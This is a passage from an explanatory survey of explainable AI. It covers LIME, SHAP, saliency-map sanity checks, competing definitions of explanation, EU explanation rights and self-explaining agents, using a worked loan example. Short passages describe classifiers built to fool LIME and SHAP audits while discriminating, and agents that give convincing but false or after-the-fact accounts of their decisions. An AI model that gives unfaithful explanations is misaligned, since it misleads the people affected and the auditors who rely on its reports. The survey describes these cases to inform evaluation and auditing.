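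The loan example has only eight possible cases, so sampling is unnecessary. Let D² be the number of facts on which a case differs from the refused applicant, and let the output be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The table shows the best weighted sum for two widths of neighbourhood.

| Effect of each changed fact on a variation's weight | Gaining a steady income | Clearing the debt | Missing payments |
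|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | +0.44 | +0.44 | −0.56 |
| Cuts it to a tenth | +0.83 | +0.83 | −0.17 |

Missed payments matter most in the wider neighbourhood and least in the narrower one. The narrower result is closer to what the applicant needs to know, because either of the other two changes would get her the loan, while missing payments would leave her refused. The formula doesn't determine which width is right. With larger models, the random sampling also adds variation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

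Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words. They then applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy fell to 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. A version trained on cleaned-up posts did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%).

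They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photos, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and then showed them the same photos with LIME's explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
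| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude flaw, although some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The experiment didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so it doesn't show whether explanations also help people keep trusting a model that deserves it.

### SHAP

LIME's weighted sum does not have to give the right answer even for the case it explains. With the wider neighbourhood above, it gives the refused applicant 0.26, although the bank's output is 0. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) that avoids this. They required an explanation to have three properties:

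- Local accuracy: the contributions of all the facts, added to a base value, equal the model's output for the case.
- Missingness: a fact that is absent from the case gets a contribution of zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its contribution does not fall.

Only one way of dividing up the output has all three properties. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players:

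φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the contribution of fact i, and n is the number of facts. The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the facts in S are known. In other words, one reveals the facts one at a time, notes how far each moves the average output, and then averages those movements over every possible order.

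Take all eight kinds of loan applicant as equally likely. The bank approves three of them, so the base value is 3/8. The refused applicant's lack of income (I), large debt (D) and clean payment record (M) can come out in six orders:

| Order | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, M | −1/8 | −1/4 | 0 |
| I, M, D | −1/8 | −1/2 | +1/4 |
| D, I, M | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
| D, M, I | −1/2 | −1/8 | +1/4 |
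| M, I, D | −1/4 | −1/2 | +3/8 |
| M, D, I | −1/2 | −1/4 | +3/8 |
| Average | −7/24 | −7/24 | +5/24 |

In the first row, the lack of income lowers the average from 3/8 to 1/4, because the bank approves only one of the four kinds of applicant without a steady income. The debt then lowers it to 0, and the payment record makes no difference. In the last row, the clean payment record comes first and raises the average from 3/8 to 3/4. The three contributions add up to −3/8, which takes the base value of 3/8 down to the actual output of 0.

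The payment record gets a credit of 5/24 even though it could not have changed this refusal. The number answers a different question: compared with an average applicant, how much does this fact raise or lower the expected chance of approval, averaged over the orders in which someone might learn the facts? An applicant who wants to know what to change has no use for that credit. (An explanation by sufficient reasons, meaning a smallest set of facts that fixes the decision, would leave the payment record out.)

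The answer also depends on the comparison group and the output being explained. If the bank compares her only with applicants who have clean records, the payment record contributes nothing, while income and debt contribute −3/8 each. If the bank explains the network's score instead of its yes-or-no decision, the payment record contributes the most, at +1, while income and debt contribute −0.5 each. All these figures are correct, so a bank that gives customers SHAP values should also tell them which comparison group and output it used.

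Calculating the values exactly means covering every set of facts, which is impractical when there are many. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values, for example by fitting a weighted sum as LIME does, but with weights derived from the Shapley formula. These estimates often treat the facts as independent, so they may rely on combinations that never occur in real cases.

Local accuracy, like fidelity, concerns only outputs, so the bank's rule and both loan networks get the same SHAP values. This limits how well SHAP answers Rudin's objection that an explanation can match a black box without using the same information.

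### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's classification. The simplest kind uses the same backward calculation as training:

1. Run the picture through the network and take the score of the class it chose.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find the slope of that score for each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly.
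3. Draw the slopes as an image, with the steepest ones brightest.

Saliency maps require access to the weights, unlike LIME and SHAP, but they still explain the output in terms of the inputs, not the hidden units. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a blank picture to the real one. GradCAM measures slopes at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided backpropagation sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the hidden units, which gives cleaner-looking pictures.

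Guided backpropagation can leave out the reason for a decision, as the loan networks show. One applicant has a steady income and no large debt, but she has missed payments. The bank would approve her if her record were clean. In both networks, the plain slopes of the score are +1 for income, −1 for debt and −2 for missed payments. Guided backpropagation ignores any hidden unit that counts against the applicant, so it gives +2, −1 and −1 for the original network and +1, −1 and 0 for the tidier one. The two networks always give the same score, yet their explanations differ, and the second leaves out the missed payments that led the bank to refuse her.

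### Testing whether explanations depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency methods depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map after each step. Random weights contain no learned information about birds, so if the map still outlines a bird in the image, it cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

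Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a version of GradCAM combined with it, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original, but the outline of the bird remained visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

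Another test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a network could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map can therefore look convincing because it traces the object in the picture.

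*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) defended guided backpropagation by questioning the test pictures. Most showed one object in the middle, so even a random network might respond mainly to that object, and the right maps for a random and a trained network might be similar. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks on which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image joined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Plain slopes and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for a trained network, but both photos for a random one.

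This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, so Adebayo's results do not make it useless for every task. But passing the revised test is weak evidence for it, since Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that left the slopes unmodified responded to random weights. That fits the loan example, where discarding slopes caused the trouble. Researchers still use the original check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

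A model's owner can also design it to produce misleading LIME and SHAP explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases on race or gender alone, yet both methods often gave harmless-looking explanations of their decisions. This matters most to regulators, who may have to rely on access that the owner controls, and much less to developers checking their own models, who have no reason to deceive themselves. Work on defences continues, including a proposal in *SHLIME* (2025), but a clean LIME or SHAP report should not be enough to clear a model of discrimination.

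### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation that accurately reflects a model may still not help the person using the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. In one, people looked for deceptive hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, they classified the sentiment of a text, and explanations made little difference. According to the reanalysis, this was because the explanations added little useful information to what people were already using. This may also be why DARPA's studies found no benefit on easy tasks.

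*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people had to decide whether a text was written by a human or an AI. Five kinds of explanation raised their accuracy on human-written texts to between 59.9% and 63.3%. None raised it above 50%, the rate expected from guessing, on AI-written texts. An explanation can therefore help people with one kind of case but not the other, and a single average would hide the difference.

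The researchers then used records of people's decisions to train a language model to write more helpful explanations. People who read these were right 63.8% of the time overall, and most of the advantage over the other explanations seemed to come from AI-written texts. The human records were important because a language model used in place of the participants scored 76.4% with explanations written without this training, while people did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that the language model could already recognise AI-written text. Tests that use language models as stand-ins for people could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps.

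These explanations were written in words, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. Its training method was also designed to improve human decisions, and an explanation can lead someone to the right answer without describing how the AI reached its own.

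## What counts as an explanation: the definitions since 2016

Whether a helpful but unfaithful account counts as an explanation depends on the definition, and researchers have never agreed on one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what the word meant. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and reported that researchers still often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still relies on Lipton's categories and calls interpretability ill-defined.

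The choice of definition matters because an explanation that meets one can be useless, or even false, under another. The refused loan applicant is a good test case because anyone can work out the correct answer in her case.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers anything else people can learn from the model after it has decided. Transparency has three levels:

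- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has a meaning that a person can put into words.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it always arrives at the same solution.

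The loan network is simulatable, because a person can work through its eleven numbers by hand. It is not decomposable, because one hidden unit adds income to missed payments, a sum that means nothing in lending. It also lacks algorithmic transparency if a bank trains it by gradient descent, which can reach different weights from different starting points. So whether the network is interpretable depends on which level someone has in mind.

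Decomposability can also give false confidence. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Either weight is easy to describe, but a reader who took it as the effect of the vaccine could be badly wrong.

Post-hoc explanations include LIME's weighted sums, saliency maps, similar past cases and verbal accounts. Lipton notes that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense. Nobody can follow the workings of a colleague's brain, and the process people use to explain a decision may differ from the one they used to make it. A definition that required transparency would therefore exclude almost every explanation people give one another.

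A definition that accepted any post-hoc account as an explanation would be too broad. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to choose actions and another learns to describe the first model's strategy in words. The second model is trained on explanations that human players gave, so it learns to produce what a person would have said. Its explanations may not describe how the first model chose its actions, even if they sound sensible.

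Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. This definition covers both transparent models and post-hoc accounts, and it does not require the account to be true. They argue that people need an explanation when those who set up a problem could not write down everything they wanted. Postal code sorting does not need one, either because mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that the system works.

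They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. A bank can use statistics to estimate the chance that a borrower will not repay. But it probably can't write out everything it means by fair lending, so somebody has to look at the reasons for its decisions. The pneumonia project is another example of incompleteness. Its models had the goal of predicting deaths, and that goal didn't account for doctors changing the treatment in response.

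### An answer to someone's question

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) thought that AI researchers were relying on their intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other. He defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and concluded that people's explanations are contrastive, selected, causal and social.

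A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" Miller calls what happened the "fact" and what the person expected instead the "foil". People often leave the foil unspoken, but the answer depends on it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either.

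Miller cites a classification by Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber with three kinds of contrast. The refused applicant could ask a question of each kind:

| Contrast | Her question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Between outcomes | Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | You have a large debt and no steady income. Changing either would have got you the loan. |
| Between people | Why did you approve my neighbour, who also has a large debt? | Your neighbour has a steady income. |
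| Between times | Why did you approve me last year, when I had no steady income either? | You had no large debt then. |

The last two answers each name a single fact, which fully answers her question but is not a complete account of the refusal.

People also select which causes to include in an explanation. They rarely expect to hear every cause of an event, and they tend to ask about what seems abnormal to them. Selection keeps an explanation short, but it also gives the explainer some power over what the listener concludes. A bank that always mentioned applicants' debts and never their incomes could give a wrong impression of its policy even if every answer was true.

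Miller found that causes satisfy people better than statistics do. "We refuse most people like you" is a poor answer unless the bank also says why. But he says that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it, which he calls causal attribution, is not necessarily an explanation, because a lay user often can't interpret the chain. By this standard, printing all the loan network's sums would explain nothing to most applicants, and a MYCIN trace would explain something only to a reader who could follow the rules.

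Explanation is social in that one person passes knowledge to another and fits it to what the other seems to know. Miller therefore treats it as two processes and a product: the mental work of finding the causes and choosing among them, the explanation that results, and the exchange in which the other person comes to understand it. A refusal letter is only a product. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands allowed an exchange, because the doctor chose each question after reading the last answer.

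Miller's example of an exchange involves an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, and the program points to the eight legs. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it can only classify arthropods. A single explanation of the original label would probably not have mentioned this important limit.

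*On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a representation of the reason an AI agent decided on an action, which the explainee must find intelligible, understandable and acceptable. The paper adds that dialogue can produce such an explanation, which the agent can then store and reuse. Pat Langley's definitions, also for agents, put more weight on what an agent has to be able to do.

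Acceptability is a doubtful requirement because the refused applicant may reject a true explanation if she thinks the policy is unfair, or accept a false one if it sounds reasonable. Serafini and colleagues also allow an explanation to be independent of how the agent reached its decision, especially if the agent is a black box. An agent could therefore meet both conditions with a convincing but false account of its decision.

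### Causes that the explainee does not know yet

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives a mathematical definition of explanation that depends on what the explainee already knows. It starts from a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how some variables determine others. A context fixes every value that comes from outside the model. In the loan example, the context sets an applicant's income, debt and payment record, and one equation determines the decision from these.

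Halpern and Pearl also need a definition of cause. In its simplest form, a fact caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This fails when two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, either of which would have burned it down, because the forest would still have burned if one match were removed. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow a test in which some other variables also change, within limits. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the forest would have burned only if the first one did, so the first match counts as a cause. A sufficient cause, in their terms, is a set of facts that passes this test, even if it includes some irrelevant ones.

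Let K be the set of contexts that the explainee thinks possible. The facts X = x explain an outcome φ relative to K if four conditions hold:

- EX1: φ is true in every context in K, so the explainee already accepts that it happened.
- EX2: X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K in which X = x is true.
- EX3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies EX2.
- EX4: X = x is true in at least one context in K and false in at least one other.

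EX4 excludes anything the explainee already knows. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire, but someone who takes it for granted learns nothing from hearing about it. Halpern and Pearl also borrow an example about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work with asbestos. Someone who knows about the asbestos but not its effects needs to hear how asbestos fibres lead to cancer, while someone who already knows the effects needs to hear that Mr Johansson worked with it.

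The refused applicant is in the first position. She knows her own income, debt and payment record, so K contains only one context and none of those facts can satisfy EX4. But she does not know the bank's rule, and a more general version of the definition lets an explanation include part of the causal model. Her explanation would then be that the bank refuses people who have a large debt and no steady income.

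Now suppose that a new loan officer knows the rule but knows nothing about her except that the bank refused her. Five of the eight kinds of applicant fit. Working through the conditions gives four possible explanations:

- missed payments
- no steady income and a large debt
- no steady income and a clean payment record
- a large debt and a clean payment record

The last two are odd because a clean record counts in an applicant's favour. They qualify because only one kind of refused applicant has a clean record, and the missing income and the debt are both causes of that applicant's refusal. The officer would learn something from either explanation, but nobody would give the clean record as a reason for the refusal.

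"Missed payments" also counts as an explanation, although it is false in her case, because the basic definition includes anything that would explain the refusal if it were true. Halpern and Pearl note that it is easy to add a requirement that the explanation actually be true, and a bank would need to add it.

"No steady income" fails EX2 on its own, because the bank refuses some people without a steady income only because they missed payments. Halpern and Pearl call such an answer a partial explanation and measure its goodness by how likely it is to be a cause, given that it is true. Three of the five kinds of refused applicant have no steady income, and this is a cause of the refusal for two of those three. If all five kinds are equally likely, the goodness is 2/3. Halpern and Pearl's example is a woman who has a suntan and has been to the Canary Islands. If the chance that it was sunny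 there is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation of her tan with a goodness of 0.9, and most people would be satisfied with it.

### Facts that fix the decision

A sufficient reason has nothing to do with what the explainee knows. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, define it under the name "PI-explanation". Let f be the function that gives a decision for every possible case, and let x be the case to explain. A set of facts z is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if:

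1. every fact in z is true of x;
2. f(x*) = f(x) for every possible case x* that shares the facts in z;
3. no smaller part of z satisfies the second condition.

The only sufficient reason for the applicant's refusal is that she has a large debt and no steady income. The bank refuses everyone with both, whether or not they have missed payments. Neither fact is enough alone. "No steady income and a clean record", which passed Halpern and Pearl's conditions, is not a sufficient reason because the bank lends to such applicants if they have no large debt. Her payment record is not part of the sufficient reason, although its Shapley value is 5/24.

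A contrastive explanation of the same decision gives the smallest changes that would reverse it. She could reverse it either by gaining a steady income or by clearing the debt. The two kinds of explanation are related, because a set of facts can guarantee a decision only if it includes at least one fact altered by each change that would reverse it. Here each change alters only one fact, so the sufficient reason has to contain both her lack of a steady income and her debt.

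An applicant who has also missed payments shows why someone might want both kinds of answer. The missed payments are one sufficient reason for refusing her, and the combination of debt and no income is another. If the bank mentions only the missed payments, its answer is true, but she could repair her record and the bank would still refuse her. To get the loan, she has to repair her record and either gain an income or clear the debt.

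A single decision by a real model can have many sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues studied a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. Its decision for one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. The definition does not determine which of the 30 to give, so something like Miller's selection is still needed.

### What it costs to find a sufficient reason

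Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to find sufficient reasons for neural networks. They translate the network into linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit that records whether its cut-off is active. Then they use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying such a list or proves that there are none:

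1. Start with all the facts of the case.
2. Set one fact aside and ask the solver for a case that shares the remaining facts but gets a different decision.
3. If the solver finds one, put the fact back. If it proves that none exists, drop the fact for good.
4. Repeat until every fact has had its turn.

For the refused applicant, the solver finds approved applicants when either income or debt is set aside, so both remain in the explanation. It finds none when the payment record is set aside, so the payment record is dropped. For the applicant who also has missed payments, the result depends on the order in which these facts are set aside. Starting with income leaves only the missed payments, while starting with the payment record leaves income and debt.

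Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets with 9 to 32 facts per case, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. It took less than a second per case on average. The reasons it found contained about 60% of the facts, averaged over the data sets, and for some cases they contained every fact. Reasons that long are correct but not very helpful to a reader. Searching for the reason with the fewest facts lowered the average to about 53%, but the search did not finish within half an hour on three of the data sets.

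Pictures were much harder. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart, finding one sufficient reason took about 53 seconds, and the reason contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average. The program tried dropping pixels starting from the top left corner, so it tended to keep the lower part of the picture. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that the result is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave an equally correct but more natural-looking result for the same network.

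These costs are not just a matter of slow software. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) classifies how hard the tasks are in the worst case:

| Model | Checking that some facts fix the decision | Deciding whether a given number of facts can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Single weighted sum | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy | NP-complete |
| Neural network with hidden layers | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

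"Easy" means that the time grows only moderately with the size of the model. No known method solves NP-complete or co-NP-complete problems quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, since nobody knows how to solve them quickly even with a program that answers NP-complete questions instantly. The middle row shows that the shortest reason is easier to find for a weighted sum than for a decision tree, which is surprising because people usually think of decision trees as the readable models.

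The loan network is one of the easy cases because it simplifies to a weighted sum. For such models, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) describes a method that takes the most influential facts first and stops when they are enough to determine the decision, much as Gallant's program did in the 1980s.

Some researchers have changed the definition of a sufficient reason to get shorter ones. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) considers only combinations of facts that can really occur. For example, if nobody with a large debt had a steady income, the debt alone would be a sufficient reason for refusing the applicant. Such reasons can be less redundant, but finding them may take even longer. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding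 the shortest reason is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the other facts can change only slightly. It also proposes networks that learn to give short reasons along with their predictions.

### Faithful, plausible and justified

The bank could tell the refused applicant several things, and they differ in what they have going for them:

| Statement | Faithful to this decision? | Plausible to an outsider? | Justifies the decision? |
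|---|---|---|---|
| "You have no steady income and a large debt." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You missed payments." | No | Yes | No |
| "Your score was −0.5 and had to be above 0." | Yes | Hard to judge | No |
| "People in your position often fail to repay." | No | Yes | Partly, if the bank's records bear it out |

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds. "You missed payments" is very plausible because four of the five kinds of refused applicant have missed payments, but it is false for this applicant. She knows her own record and would notice, but an auditor who saw only the letter might not.

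The last statement in the table is about whether the bank's policy is good. The statement might be true and important even though the network processed no record of anyone's repayments when it refused her. Miller also distinguishes justification from explanation in this way. The reason behind MYCIN's tetracycline rule was a justification.

Sufficient reasons guarantee only part of what faithfulness requires. Unlike LIME's weights, they are guaranteed to be true of the decision. But like SHAP values, they are the same for the lending rule and both loan networks.

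Lipton warns that people who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where crediting decisions to "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Miller, by contrast, suggests that a less likely explanation that convinces may be better than a more likely one that does not, if the aim is to make a person trust a system and act in some positive way. He acknowledges that the explainer and the explainee then have different goals. A convincing but wrong answer could be expensive for someone deciding whether to pay off a debt or look for a job.

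Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to replace the attitude that "you'll know it when you see it" with tests, and they described three levels of testing:

- Application-grounded: real users do the real job, such as loan officers looking for wrong decisions with the help of explanations. Researchers should compare the results with how much explanations written by people help.
- Human-grounded: ordinary volunteers do a simplified task, which costs less. The apartment-price experiments were of this kind.
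- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and researchers measure a stand-in for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule. This is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in works, but it may also suit a method at an early stage or a case in which experiments on people would be unethical. Craven and Shavlik's count of the questions in TREPAN's trees belongs here.

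They suggest three tasks for volunteers: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting what the model will do, and saying what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Choosing between explanations mostly measures plausibility. Predicting is a better test, but it can still miss a serious error. Suppose the volunteers' explanation is that the bank refuses people who have missed payments and approves everyone else. They would predict the network's answer correctly for seven of the eight kinds of applicant and get only the refused applicant wrong. Asking them how she could get the loan would expose the error, because by their explanation she would already be approved and have nothing to change.

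### What European law asks for

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taken alone, this phrase is closest to Lipton's transparency, since it concerns how the system works. It does not specify how much a company has to reveal or whether the person has to be able to understand that information.

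The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in February 2025. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an earlier ruling had found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least didn't give enough reasons for withholding that information. The Vienna court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

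MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the EU's top court requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling customers how much the result would have changed with different data could be. If the company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must turn to an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

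This is closest to a contrastive explanation. The court also held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, so what counts as an explanation depends on who receives it, as in the definitions by Miller and by Halpern and Pearl. To support a challenge, the explanation must also be faithful. Lipton argued in 2016 that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false and offers a way to correct the decision if they are. "You have a large debt" meets the first condition because the applicant can produce a statement showing that she has paid it off, but a score of −0.5 gives her nothing to check.

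The EU's AI Act adds another right in Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right could cover the refused applicant, because systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes.

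"Main elements" comes closest to Miller's selected explanation, because it requires only the important causes. Article 86 also covers how much of the decision came from the AI system and how much from the people using it, which none of the formal definitions address. A loan officer who always follows the network would owe the applicant a different explanation from one who often overrules it, even if the network gave the same output.

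It is unclear when people can start using this right. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amending law of 2026 left it unchanged and postponed only some duties and types of system. Article 86 may therefore formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services. A refused loan applicant therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then. In the meantime, her stronger claim is under the data protection law.

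## Agents that account for their actions

A loan decision takes a fixed set of facts and produces one answer, but a robot crossing a building makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. Someone who asks about one of those choices may want to know what the robot was trying to achieve, what information it had then, which other options it had, or why it abandoned its plan. The situation may have changed by the time anyone asks, so the agent needs a record of its past to answer.

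### Debrief, 1994

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that answered questions about TacAir-Soar, another program, which simulated a fighter pilot. In the example mission, TacAir-Soar patrols in a loop, picks up an unknown aircraft on radar, gets confirmation from a surveillance plane that the aircraft is hostile, shoots it down and resumes its patrol. Afterwards, the user reads a summary of the mission, selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

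More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, so a trace in the style of MYCIN would have been very long. Debrief instead stored the situation at each important decision and worked out the reasons later by experiment:

1. Recall the situation in which the pilot program made the decision.
2. Run the pilot program again on a copy of that situation, disconnected from the simulator, and check that it makes the same decision.
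3. Remove one fact from the copy and run it again. If the decision changes, that fact mattered, and the new decision is an alternative worth reporting.
4. Repeat this for the other facts. If a fact that mattered has parts, test the parts too.

To explain the weapons decision, Debrief reran it seven times with altered facts, twice to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five times to find out which facts about it did. Debrief also named an alternative, flying closer to the aircraft. When the user asked why the pilot program had concluded that it was allowed to attack, Debrief listed the electronic identification and the confirmation from the surveillance plane.

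These reasons come from rerunning the program that made the decision, so they are more likely to be faithful than those of a separate explainer like Wick and Thompson's. But testing one fact at a time can miss a cause when another fact would have been enough by itself, as with Halpern and Pearl's two arsonists. Johnson also mentions that Debrief could overlook a decision that depended on the absence of something, unless the programmers had recorded the absence explicitly, for example as "unknown".

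US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They often wanted to ask about the beliefs an explanation mentioned, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. Johnson gives no figures and did not compare these pilots with others who had no explanations.

### Explainable and justified agency

More than twenty years later, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, still knew of no agent that could do everything they thought necessary. Debrief and the explanation system in *Full Spectrum Command* came closest, but their agents followed knowledge that people had written for them and did not make their own plans. Langley and colleagues required four abilities:

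- explaining how it made a plan, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose one;
- reporting what it did, in as much or as little detail as the listener wants, and relating its actions to its goals and plans;
- explaining how events departed from the plan, how it adapted and what might have worked better;
- putting all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

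An agent with these abilities needs an episodic memory that stores the situations it met, the options it weighed and its reasons at the time. Langley and colleagues suggested testing such agents partly by checking whether people could predict their behaviour after talking to them.

In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) added society's norms, meaning its laws, customs and moral rules. He says a system has justified agency if it follows these norms and explains its activities in terms of them. When norms conflict, it has to explain which one took priority. His example is a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and drives on a pavement, then explains that saving a life mattered more than traffic law.

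Langley hypothesized that an agent that can explain itself and follow norms needs no further mechanisms to justify its conduct. He proposed building the two abilities separately, combining them and testing the result, perhaps in a simulated city with traffic. The hypothesis depends on norms working much like ordinary goals inside a planner, and Langley accepts that they may not.

He also requires that the reasons an agent gives be the ones it acted on, which excludes an agent that acts for one reason and later offers a more respectable one. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) uses "justification" more loosely, for an argument that a decision is correct, whether or not it reflects how the system decided. Under that definition, a system can justify its decisions even if nobody can interpret how it makes them.

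### Answering with goals and beliefs

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps separate records of what it treats as true (its beliefs), what it is meant to bring about (its desires) and which plans it has adopted (its intentions). These names are labels for data and do not imply a mind, but they are useful for explanation because people describe their own actions in the same terms. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) gives the example of a boy who opens a window. His action can be explained by a goal ("he wanted to see who was outside") or by a belief ("he believed someone was outside"), and a listener who hears one explanation can guess the other.

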